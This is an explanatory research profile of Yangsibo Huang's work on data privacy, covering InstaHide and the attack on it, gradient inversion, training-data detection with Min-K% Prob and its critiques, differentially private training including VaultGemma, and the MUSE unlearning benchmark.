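# Yangsibo Huang's research on training-data detection, machine unlearning and the durability of AI safeguards

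## Who Yangsibo Huang is, and her early work on data privacy

Yangsibo Huang is a machine learning researcher who studies how models leak or retain the data they learned from, and whether the protections against leakage and misuse work. Her first papers, from 2019, were on medical imaging and radiotherapy. In 2020 she began to publish on privacy, with methods for hiding the images and text used to train a model. Her later papers study how to tell what a large language model was trained on, how to make it unlearn some of that data, and how durable its safety measures are.

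Huang studied computer science at Zhejiang University in China and began a PhD in electrical and computer engineering at Princeton in 2019, according to her *Curriculum Vitae*. Her advisers were Kai Li, who builds distributed computing systems, and Sanjeev Arora, who works on the mathematics of deep learning. Schultz (2020) recounts in *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team* that Li suggested her research theme when she visited the campus that spring. Hospitals want to learn from each other's patient data but may not share it. She later held research internships at Meta and Google, and Princeton gave her its Wallace Memorial Fellowship, which the conference platform Underline dates to 2023–24. She was still a doctoral student at the end of 2023 and joined Google afterwards. Her own page, which includes a paper from January 2025, lists her as a research scientist at Google in New York and does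 not mention Google DeepMind. Nearly all her work is co-authored, and the dblp bibliography lists her first on most of the early privacy papers.

### Some terms

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probabilities of the tokens that did come next in the training text. Models memorize some of that text, which means they retain particular examples and can repeat or reveal them.

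Membership inference means testing whether a text or record was in a model's training data, often by checking whether the model's predictions on it are unusually confident. In 2023, Huang co-developed Min-K% Prob, a membership inference test for language models. Researchers often grade such tests by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the test ranks a random training example above a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

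Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. MUSE, a 2024 benchmark from Huang and others, measures how well that works. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and change them, for example by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. A later study, which Huang co-wrote, examines whether safeguards against harmful help, such as training a model to refuse, survive changes to those parameters.

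### InstaHide and the attack on it

Federated learning lets several parties, such as hospitals, train one model without pooling their data. Each party uses its own data to compute how the model's parameters should change, then sends those changes, called a gradient, to a central server. The server averages the gradients, updates the model and sends it back for the next round. Researchers showed in 2019 that someone who intercepts a gradient can sometimes reconstruct the training images used to compute it.

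Differential privacy adds calibrated noise so that no single record can noticeably alter the result. At the time, this noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by about 20 points. Cryptographic methods slowed training by orders of magnitude. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed *InstaHide* as an alternative that would have less effect on accuracy and training speed.

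A hospital using InstaHide disguises each image before training on it. It picks a second private image at random and, in the safer of two versions, adds k − 2 random images from a large public collection. It blends all k of them pixel by pixel, using random weights that sum to one and that never exceed a set cap (0.65 in the experiments). It also blends the labels of the two private images. Then it tosses a coin for every pixel and, on tails, reverses the sign of the pixel's value. In symbols, the disguised image is

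x̃ = σ ∘ (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₖxₖ),

where the x's are the images, the λ's the weights, σ a random pattern of +1s and −1s, and ∘ multiplication pixel by pixel. Every image gets new partners, weights and signs in every pass through the data, in imitation of a cryptographic key that nobody uses twice. The result looks like noise to a person, yet a network can learn from it. With k = 4, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.8% to 90.7%, against 72.0% for differential privacy, and training took less than 5% longer.

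The privacy claim rested on a conjecture about how much work an attack would take. Huang and colleagues argued that an attacker would have to find out which public images went into the blend, which means about 10¹⁴ combinations with some ten million candidates and k = 4. They linked the search to a problem known to be hard for worst-case inputs and tried several attacks themselves without much success. They also published a challenge with 5,000 encodings of 100 secret images, made with k = 6.

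Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, rebuilt all 100 images almost perfectly in under an hour. The sign flips protected only the signs, since an attacker can work with the sizes of the pixel values, an equivalence Huang's group had noted in a footnote. Encodings of the same picture could also still be recognised as related, which made the enormous search unnecessary. Raising k was supposed to increase security but reduced it, because the more public images go into a blend, the more they average out into harmless noise.

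The same paper contains proofs that apply beyond InstaHide and show a conflict between an encoding's usefulness and strong secrecy. In one, Carlini and colleagues consider two datasets of n examples that differ in a single example. If an encoding scheme allows even 51% accuracy on a non-trivial family of tasks, some attacker can tell which dataset was encoded with probability 1/2 plus a term of order 1/n. This advantage over guessing shrinks as the dataset grows, and by itself it would not worry a hospital. A second theorem describes a more serious leak. If a model can predict labels from encodings, and the same encodings serve many unrelated labelling tasks, then the combined predictions act like a fingerprint, and an attacker can tell the encodings of two images apart with high probability.

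Bell Labs nonetheless awarded InstaHide second place, worth $50,000, in its 2020 prize. Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, called this a grave error, though he later added that the InstaHide team had told the committee about the attack. He mainly complained that the paper never defined privacy, so nobody could refute its claims until the challenge appeared. The hardness argument showed that some inputs are hard to recover, whereas a proof of differential privacy covers every dataset. He also praised the first author, Huang, for careful experiments and correct code.

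In a revised version of their paper, Huang and colleagues replied that the attack's running time grows with the cube of the dataset's size, and that it needs the encodings themselves, while an eavesdropper on federated learning sees only gradients computed from them. The second reply has some force, but it retreats from their original argument that the images would be safe even if the attacker had every encoding. Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* that randomly altering the images as well stops the first attack, but they then broke that version too.

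### What can be rebuilt from gradients

Huang, Gupta and colleagues tested the narrower claim the following year in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021). They studied attacks that start with a guess at the private images and adjust it until it produces the gradient the attacker intercepted. They found that the strongest attack they could run relied on two pieces of information that federated learning does not require anyone to share.

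One assumption was that the attacker knows the batch-normalization statistics, which are the mean and variance of the private batch at certain layers of the network. Without them, the attack still recovered a batch of 16 low-resolution images, though with details missing, but it produced nothing recognisable from a single high-resolution photograph. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption can be realistic, for instance in shallow networks that have no such layers. The other assumption was that the attacker knows the images' labels. An attacker can work out the label of a lone image from its gradient, but when several images in a batch share a label, existing methods cannot determine how many do, and the reconstructions get worse.

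They then restored both of the attacker's advantages and tested the defences on CIFAR-10. Earlier work had recommended pruning, which sets the smallest 70% of gradient entries to zero. Images were still recognisable with 90% pruning. Pruning seemed safe at 99.9%, but this lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 83.6%. The weaker version of InstaHide, which doesn't use public images, left vague outlines at a batch size of 32. Combining it with 90% pruning made the reconstructions almost unrecognisable and lowered accuracy by about seven points.

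The paper also reports how long it takes to recover one image. Without a defence, it took 15 minutes on one graphics card. With InstaHide and 500,000 images, the estimate was 4.2 million hours. That estimate assumes that an attacker must first recover the whole dataset, as Carlini's team did. It doesn't establish a minimum time for other attacks, and the original security claim had failed because of the same weakness.

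The conclusion that defences could hold off then-current attacks with only minor losses of accuracy is now outdated. In *Learning To Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a model on auxiliary data to reverse gradients and broke existing defences on both images and text. They argued that earlier findings had understated the risk, especially for gradient compression, which includes pruning. By 2026 researchers had extended gradient inversion to large batches, to leakage that builds up over many rounds and to language models, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026). The 2021 advice to use larger batches is therefore less reassuring than it was. The finding about assumptions has held up better, because designers can use it to decide what information to keep private.

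### Checking that data is gone

Patients can also withdraw consent after training, and privacy law may then require a hospital to remove their data from the model as well as from its files. *EMA* (Ensembled Membership Auditing; Huang, Li and Li, 2021) was Huang's first work on how to check that this has been done. It uses membership inference, usually treated as a privacy attack, as an auditing method. The auditor sees only the model's outputs, but knows the training algorithm and has a separate calibration set of similar data.

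In the first step of the audit, the auditor trains a model on part of the calibration set and finds the thresholds that best separate its training examples from other examples. The thresholds apply to three measures: whether the prediction is correct, how much probability the right label gets, and how concentrated the probabilities are. A record that passes any one threshold counts as memorized. These individual verdicts are right only about 70% of the time on benchmark data, so the second step uses a statistical test to compare the verdicts for the whole set with those expected if every record were memorized. If the p-value is 0.1 or less, the auditor concludes that the model has not memorized the set.

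On handwritten digits, EMA scored 1.00 for every batch used in training and 0.00 for batches that were not, even when half the calibration images were noisy or rotated. An earlier method by Liu and colleagues wrongly identified unused digits as training data because they resembled the training digits. On chest X-rays, that method made the opposite error, reporting that all five batches used in training had not been used, while EMA got every case right.

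Huang and colleagues overinterpret the p-value by treating it as the probability that the model memorized the data. A high p-value shows only that the test found no evidence that the data was absent. The experiments also compared only data used in training with data never used. None of them audited a model from which someone had tried to remove data after training, which is the harder case and the one that matters legally.

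### Models that look up private text

One way to make removal easier is to keep private text out of the parameters and let the model look it up. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), which introduced the Retro model, suggested that developers could train the parameters with differential privacy and put the private data in the retrieval database. The paper also warned that retrieval lets a model copy text directly.

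Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, measured the danger on a simpler design, the nearest-neighbour language model. Its datastore holds contexts from a body of text, each encoded as a vector and paired with the word that came next. Given a prompt, the model finds the k closest stored contexts, turns their next words into a probability distribution, and mixes that with its ordinary prediction:

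p(y|x) = λ p_kNN(y|x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y|x).

The private data were about 500,000 emails from Enron, and the language model was GPT-2. The attackers could query the model but not see inside it. They tried to extract phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses, and, separately, to reconstruct whole passages. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, so a lower score is better.

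| Model | Perplexity | Personal identifiers extracted | Passages reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on the emails | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| Public model with email datastore | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Fine-tuned, with email datastore | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that a private datastore leaks more than fine-tuning does. The datastore leaked more identifiers, but the gap was small (35 against 28), and on its own it leaked slightly fewer whole passages. The evidence is stronger that moving private text into a datastore does not make it safe, and that combining a datastore with fine-tuning leaks the most on both measures.

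Cleaning works when the sensitive items are easy to spot. The group replaced each identifier with an end-of-text marker, a dummy value or a random public one, and fine-tuned the encoder on the cleaned emails. The number of identifiers extracted fell from 54 to zero, while perplexity rose only from 16.12 to between 16.38 and 16.83. They also tried separate encoders for the stored text and the prompt. Using the cleaned emails for only the prompt's encoder reduced leakage to zero or one identifier and kept perplexity below 16.3. When they used them for only the stored text's encoder, 16 to 23 identifiers still leaked, so the prompt's encoder matters more.

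Secrets that follow no pattern, such as a confidential plan described in ordinary prose, are harder to protect because no filter can pick them out. Mixing public text into the datastore and the encoder's training data helped only modestly. The group also cautioned that its findings may not apply to retrieval models with a different architecture, such as Retro.

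## Detecting whether a text was in a model's training data

An auditor using EMA knew the training algorithm and had similar data to compare against. People outside a company that sells a language model usually have neither. By 2023 many developers had become reluctant to disclose their training text, so outsiders could not check whether a model had trained on a novelist's book or whether a benchmark's questions had leaked into the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for a tester who has a text and can see the probability the model assigns to each token, but knows nothing about the training data. Huang is fourth of the paper's eight authors.

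In the strongest earlier tests, the tester trained reference models on similar data to measure how predictable a text is to a model that has never seen it. For a large language model, similar data is usually unavailable and the training would cost too much. Pretraining also leaves a fainter trace of each text than fine-tuning does, because developers typically train on the pretraining data only about once.

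### Min-K% Prob

The obvious test is to average the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the text and call the text seen if the average is high. Most tokens in any passage are easy to predict, however, and they dilute the average. Shi and colleagues reasoned that an unseen text tends to contain a few words that the model finds very unlikely, while a text from the training data contains fewer of them. Their test, Min-K% Prob, therefore ignores the easy tokens:

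Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the E tokens that make up the least likely k% of text x. A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data. The group found that k = 20 worked best on a validation set and kept that value throughout.

The table shows how this works for a text of ten tokens, with invented numbers.

| | Log-probabilities of the ten tokens | Mean | Min-20% |
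|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen text | −0.2, −0.5, −0.1, −1.0, −0.3, −6.0, −0.4, −0.2, −4.0, −0.3 | −1.3 | −5.0 |
| Seen text | −0.2, −0.5, −0.1, −1.0, −0.3, −2.5, −0.4, −0.2, −1.5, −0.3 | −0.7 | −2.0 |

Only two tokens differ. The first has a probability of about 0.25% in the unseen text and 8% in the seen one. The means differ by 0.6 and the Min-20% scores by 3.0. The wider gap helps detection only if Min-20% scores don't also vary proportionally more between ordinary texts, which has to be tested by experiment.

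The formula gives an unseen text in plain, common words a score like that of a seen one, because the text has no very unlikely tokens. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pointed out this weakness in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* and proposed a correction based on how common each token is in general.

### The 2023 results

Shi and colleagues measured accuracy with their benchmark, WikiMIA, which uses dates to infer whether a model saw a text in training. It has 394 Wikipedia pages about events from 2023 onwards, which models released earlier cannot have seen. Another 394 event pages, all several years older, serve as seen text because developers commonly train on Wikipedia.

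Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72 across five models with 2.8 to 66 billion parameters, tested on the original pages and on paraphrases written by ChatGPT. The best of five older tests, which uses perplexity and so averages over every token, had 0.67. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, Min-K% Prob still ranked the pair the wrong way round about 28% of the time. Detection became easier as the models grew from 7 to 65 billion parameters and as the excerpts grew from 32 to 256 words. The evidence for the longest excerpts is thin, since the 256-word set has only 82 texts.

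The group also applied the test to a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. They set a threshold using 50 books that earlier research found ChatGPT had memorized and 50 books first published in 2023, taking 100 excerpts of 512 words from each book. Min-K% Prob separated the two kinds of excerpt with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for perplexity. They then ran it on 100 copyrighted titles from Books3, the books portion of the Pile, a public training collection. In nearly 90% of the titles, the test flagged more than half the excerpts. Shi and colleagues called this strong evidence that GPT-3 was trained on copyrighted books from Books3.

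In a third study, the researchers mixed 200 examples from each of four benchmarks into ordinary web text, 27 million tokens in all, and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the mixture for one pass. They held out another 200 examples from each benchmark. Min-K% Prob distinguished the two groups with an average AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.84 for perplexity. This was the best controlled of the three experiments, because the seen and unseen examples came from the same source, but it also showed the smallest improvement of Min-K% Prob over perplexity.

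Planting the data also let the group vary the conditions. Examples that occurred more often were easier to detect. Lowering the learning rate tenfold, which makes each change to the parameters smaller, reduced the AUC from 0.91 to 0.64 on one benchmark and from 0.74 to 0.56 on another. Adding more web text made the planted questions easier to detect, probably because they stood out more, but news articles planted among other news articles became harder to detect as more were added. A real training set has trillions of tokens, and most of its text resembles the news articles more than the planted questions.

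### Old text against new text

The seen and unseen pages in WikiMIA are years apart. A page about an event in 2023 contains names and phrases to which any older model would assign a low probability, whether or not it was trained on Wikipedia. A test could therefore score well by detecting a page's date or topic rather than whether the page was in the training data.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters. The colleagues included Shi and Luke Zettlemoyer, who also co-wrote the Min-K% Prob paper. The team tested Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, and took the seen and unseen texts from the Pile's own training and test portions. The resulting benchmark is MIMIR. Splitting a shuffled collection this way avoids a large shift between the two sets, as *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) explains.

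Five tests barely beat guessing in most domains. On Wikipedia pages, with the largest model (12 billion parameters), Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.517. Duan and colleagues then kept the model and the source of the seen pages, but replaced the unseen pages with ones created from August 2023 onwards. The AUC rose to 0.719, almost exactly Min-K% Prob's average on WikiMIA. Duan and colleagues cautioned that they could not reproduce the original setup, and so could not attribute the whole difference to dates.

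They give two reasons for the poor results on MIMIR. A model trained in a single pass over a huge dataset retains little of any one text. Unseen text also overlaps heavily with seen text. On average, over 30% of the seven-token sequences in unseen Wikipedia pages also occurred in the training data, compared with 13.9% for the pages from 2023. This overlap makes it unclear what "unseen" should mean. A paraphrase of a leaked business plan is as damaging as the original, yet the tests tended to classify lightly edited training texts as unseen.

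Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that simple classifiers could reliably separate the seen and unseen texts in these benchmarks without consulting the model. A high score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show that a method detects anything the model retained. They concluded that the existing tests could not be relied on to detect copyrighted text or to audit unlearning. The point about unlearning matters because Shi and colleagues had also used Min-K% Prob to audit a model meant to have forgotten Harry Potter, and MUSE later used it as a privacy measure.

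The same problem affects the GPT-3 book study. All 50 unseen books were from 2023, so the threshold might separate older prose from newer prose. The 20 Books3 titles with the highest rates came out between 1987 and 2018, so such a threshold would flag them even if OpenAI had never used them. The study had no comparison group of older books known to be absent from the training data. The AUC of 0.88 also did not carry over to a different GPT-3 model. Weichao Zhang and colleagues tested Min-K% Prob on that model with a benchmark built from the book data and got an AUC of 0.639. GPT-3 may well have trained on those books, but the study is much weaker evidence for it than its authors claimed.

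In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) extended this to a general argument about proof, with lawsuits in mind. A convincing accusation needs a test with a low false positive rate, meaning it would rarely flag the text if the developer had not used it. Measuring that rate requires models like the accused one but trained without the text. An outsider can't produce them because they don't know the rest of the training data and can't afford to retrain the model.

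They accept three other kinds of evidence. The first is membership inference on canaries, which are strings that an owner plants in her text before publication. If she chose each string at random from many candidates, the unpublished candidates show how the model treats strings it has never seen. The second is watermarks in the data, and the third is getting the model to reproduce the text itself. Canaries and watermarks have to be in place before the developer collects the data, so they cannot help with books already in circulation.

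### Stronger tests and pooled evidence

The near-random scores on MIMIR could mean that the tests were poor, or that the models retained too little of their training data to detect. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to determine which explanation was right by training the compute-intensive reference models that others had avoided. They trained more than 4,000, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. For each attack they used 128 models, each trained on a random half of the data, so that they could compare models that had trained on a given text with models that had not.

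Under normal conditions, with one pass over an amount of data suited to the model's size, the best AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model, with about a billion, scored 0.553. Over ten passes through the data, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. So tests that use little compute do miss some of the signal, but even a tester who knows the training setup and can train thousands of models finds only a modest signal after one pass. Hayes and colleagues treat their scores as a ceiling for tests that use less compute, which is reasonable for models of this size, though much larger ones might retain more.

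They also found that a positive membership test does not show that a model can recite the text. Of the 1,000 texts that their test ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were. Even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Other researchers have continued to refine tests based on token probabilities. In response to MIMIR, *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2024) tracks how the model's errors change from token to token, whereas earlier tests reduced each text to one overall measure. *Gap-K%* (Kwak and Kim, 2026) measures how far each actual token's probability falls below that of the model's top prediction, averages this gap over neighbouring tokens, and keeps the largest 20% of these averages. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language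 Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a measure of the model's uncertainty from its prediction error, so that text that is merely predictable is not mistaken for training data.

| Benchmark | How the unseen text differs | Min-K% Prob (AUC) | New test (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, 64-word texts (Kwak and Kim) | Later date | 0.658 | 0.784 |
| WikiMIA, all lengths (Ke and colleagues) | Later date | 0.676 | 0.696 |
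| StackMIAsub, from Stack Exchange (Ke and colleagues) | Later date | 0.593 | 0.628 |
| MIMIR, Wikipedia, Pythia-12B (Kwak and Kim) | Same collection, high overlap removed | 0.542 | 0.586 |

The new tests' WikiMIA scores are not directly comparable because the two rows use different models and text lengths, but both tests improve on Min-K% Prob. The best score on the benchmark without a date gap is still below 0.6, and most of the apparent progress comes from data that a classifier might sort into training and non-training texts without using the model.

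Testing many passages together is more promising than testing them one at a time. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference does work on language models when the tester has many documents. They adapted dataset inference, a method for testing whether a developer used a whole collection, and combined the weak signals from individual paragraphs to judge whether a document or set of documents was in the training data.

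A rough calculation shows why averaging scores over many paragraphs can work. Suppose the scores of seen and unseen paragraphs follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.52. If the paragraphs are independent, averaging 100 of them raises the AUC to about 0.69, and averaging 1,000 raises it to about 0.94. A newspaper or publisher has that much text, but a person worried about one email does not. Averaging also magnifies differences in date or style as much as it does traces of training, so the owner still needs comparison text of the same kind and period that the developer certainly never had, such as unpublished drafts.

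### Training with differential privacy

A failed membership test is weak reassurance, since a better test may come along. Differential privacy, the noise-based method to which InstaHide was an alternative, gives a guarantee that holds against every test, including future ones. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set O of possible trained models,

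Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

Suppose D includes a text that D′ leaves out, and O is the set of models for which a membership test labels that text "seen". The left side is then the chance of a correct detection, and the probability on the right is the chance of a false alarm. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, a test that falsely flags 1% of unseen texts can detect at most 7.4% of seen ones. With ε = 10, the multiplier e^ε is about 22,000, so the formula rules out almost nothing at the same false alarm rate, although real attacks may detect far fewer texts than it allows.

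The usual method, DP-SGD, computes a gradient for each training example and shrinks any that exceed a fixed length, so that no single example can change the model much. It then averages the gradients and adds noise. Larger batches reduce the noise's effect but require more computation.

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out how best to spend a fixed computing budget when training with differential privacy. Huang is second of twelve authors. They trained models with 4.5 to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels and fitted curves to the results. The best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one and trains on far more text for its size. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters with privacy and about 10 billion without it. Well-chosen settings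 needed 5 to 100 times less computation than standard ones.

More computing power eventually stops helping unless the developer also has more people's data or accepts a larger ε. For example, McKenna and colleagues suggest that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people and an ε of about 10. An ε that large offers little formal protection against membership inference, as the calculation above shows.

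Google used a modified version of these scaling laws to train VaultGemma, an open-weight model with a billion parameters, and predicted its final training error to within 1%. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) lists Huang as a core contributor. The model's differential privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's team gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no exact or approximate memorization, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some.

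VaultGemma's privacy protection made it less accurate. It answered 11% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, against 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size. Google's team judged it about as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller gap in generated text. On science topics, VaultGemma's average score for factual accuracy was 39.5%, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2, a model from 2019. Gemma 3 also has a newer training recipe, so privacy may not account for the whole difference between the two.

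Google's finding of no memorization depended on which samples its team tested. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi repeated the test in 2026 on about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word. Gemma 2 2B, which has a similar recipe but is twice the size and lacks differential privacy, completed 10.9%, and Llama 3.2 1B completed 10.7%. Two of 200 open-ended queries also produced details of real people, but the researchers could not establish that these came from the training data.

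None of this violates the guarantee, which treats each copy of a repeated sequence as a separate item. Protection weakens as the number of copies grows, so an ε of 2 for one copy becomes 10 for five. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, and popular text also recurs across the web. Nobody outside Google knows how often VaultGemma trained on the passages Diwan and colleagues chose, so the 7.6% cannot be matched to a particular ε. A guarantee covering everything one person contributed would be stronger, and McKenna and colleagues had warned that training on user data may require one.

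## Unlearning and copyright: what MUSE and related studies found

The Min-K% Prob paper, by Shi and colleagues, includes an early audit of machine unlearning. It tested "Who's Harry Potter", a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned in 2023 to forget the Harry Potter novels. Shi and colleagues cut the first four novels into about 1,000 passages of 512 words and compared each passage's Min-K% score under the original and unlearned models. They flagged 188 passages as possibly not forgotten because the two scores differed by less than about 15%.

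They then gave the unlearned model the first 200 words of each flagged passage, sampled 20 continuations, and had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 5 how closely they matched the real story. The paper reports that 5.3% of completions scored 4 or more, but also that ten passages did. Ten of 188 passages is 5.3%, so the percentage may count passages rather than completions.

The group also asked the model questions about the series. Its answers to 103 flagged questions contained 23% of the words in the reference answers on average, compared with 10% for the other questions. Asked what guards the vaults at Gringotts, the wizards' bank, the model correctly answered that it was a dragon but placed the bank in an invented "Harry Roper" series, so the fine-tuning had changed the name without removing the fact. The audit didn't include a model that had never been trained on the novels for comparison. Plots and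 characters also appear in reviews and on fan sites, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model still retains the books themselves.

### How MUSE works

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) provided that comparison in *MUSE* (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation). Huang, Jaechan Lee and Weijia Shi contributed equally to the benchmark. It has six criteria, three for data owners and three for the company that deploys the model.

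| Criterion | Whom it serves | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| No verbatim memorization | Data owner | Overlap between the model's continuation of a forgotten passage and the real one |
| No knowledge memorization | Data owner | Overlap between its answers about the forget set and the correct ones |
| No privacy leakage | Data owner | A membership test, compared with a retrained model |
| Utility preservation | Deployer | Overlap between its answers about the retain set and the correct ones |
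| Scalability | Deployer | Utility as the forget set grows |
| Sustainability | Deployer | Utility after successive requests |

ROUGE-L measures overlap here on a scale from 0 to 100, based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and every answer had to appear word for word in the source.

One corpus, News, consists of BBC articles published after August 2023, which the group randomly divided into a forget set of 0.8 million tokens, a retain set of 1.6 million and a holdout set that no model trains on. In the other, Books, the forget set consists of Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan wiki about them, so a model must forget the novels but keep closely related knowledge. Three of the preprint's tables list the Books forget set as 1.1 million tokens. A fourth lists it as 3.3 million, which appears to be a mistake because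 that figure is given elsewhere as the size of an enlarged News set.

For each corpus, Lee and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had seen none of the texts. They fine-tuned one copy on the forget and retain sets together, then applied the unlearning methods to it. They fine-tuned another copy, the retrained model, on the retain set alone. A good unlearning method should match the retrained model's scores rather than score zero, since even a model that never read an article will get some answers about it right.

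The eight methods they tested come from four families. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards, changing the parameters so that the forget set becomes less probable. Nothing tells it when to stop. Negative preference optimization (NPO) limits the damage by minimising

L = −(2/β) · mean of log σ(−β log(f(x)/f₀(x))),

where f(x) is the probability that the changing model gives a forgotten text x, f₀(x) is the original model's, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Differentiating shows that the downward push on log f(x) has strength 2σ(β log(f/f₀)). This equals 1 at the start, the same as gradient ascent, and fades as the text becomes less probable. With the β of 0.1 used in MUSE, it has shrunk to a fifth by the time the text's log-probability has dropped by 22.

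For task vectors, the developer trains the model further on the forget set until it overfits, then subtracts the resulting parameter change from the original model. MUSE's version of the Who's Harry Potter method also trains an overfitted model, but uses it only during text generation, to lower the probability of words that the overfitted model favours. The group also combined gradient ascent and NPO with two ways of protecting utility: continued training on retained data, and a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that data.

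### What the methods achieved

These are the scores on News for seven of the ten models.

| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained (the standard) | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |
| NPO with prediction penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |
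| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8% | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6% | 28.3 |

Gradient ascent ruined the model after one pass through the forget set. NPO with retain-set training stopped almost all copying, but the model could still answer most of the questions it had answered before. On Books, the same method completely removed both kinds of memorization but reduced utility to 22.8, compared with 74.5 for the retrained model.

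In Lee and colleagues' results, the task-vector model was almost unchanged on both corpora, which contradicts their claim in the introduction that task vectors are especially effective at removing memorization. Their table also shows changes in utility from a 1.5% gain, for task vectors on News, to a total loss, although they wrote that every method reduces utility by between 24.2% and 100%. The 1.5% gain is well within the margin of error.

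Shi, Lee and colleagues report in the MUSE abstract that only one algorithm avoids severe privacy leakage, and they repeat this in the abstract of the version presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. On the News dataset, only gradient ascent fits that description, with a privacy leakage score of 5.2%, but the resulting model could no longer answer anything. On the Books dataset, gradient ascent scored −25% and no method came within 20 points of zero.

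Deletion requests also vary in size and arrive at different times. European data protection law gives a company about a month to comply, so it cannot save up requests for years and then retrain once. When Lee and colleagues enlarged the News forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, utility fell and was lowest at the largest size. They then split the same 3.3 million tokens into four requests and applied the methods to each in turn. Utility tended to fall with each request, but the total amount removed also grew each time, so the test does not isolate the harm done by repetition. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unlearn and Burn* that a model can also lose much of its accuracy by complying with malicious requests.

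### How far to trust the privacy score

MUSE measures privacy leakage by running Min-K% Prob on the forget set and the holdout set and comparing the AUC with the retrained model's:

PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model.

In the code that Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024) released for *MUSE*, the AUC runs in the opposite direction from usual because the forget set takes the place of the unseen text. An AUC near 0 means that the forgotten articles are still far more predictable to the model than new ones. On News, the retrained model has an AUC of 0.47, close to guessing. If an unlearned model has an AUC of 0.97, its leakage is (0.97 − 0.47)/0.47, or about +106%, and it has over-unlearned. The forgotten articles are then much less predictable to the model than articles it never saw, so an outsider can tell that someone tried to remove them.

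The WikiMIA results were undermined by the objection that Min-K% Prob mainly detects a text's date. That objection is weaker here because the News articles come from one source and period and were split at random, and the retrained model's near-chance AUC confirms that the two sets are alike. Five passes of fine-tuning also leave a much stronger trace than one pass of pretraining. That difference limits what a good score means in practice, because most deletion requests would concern pretraining data, on which Min-K% Prob barely beats guessing even before any unlearning.

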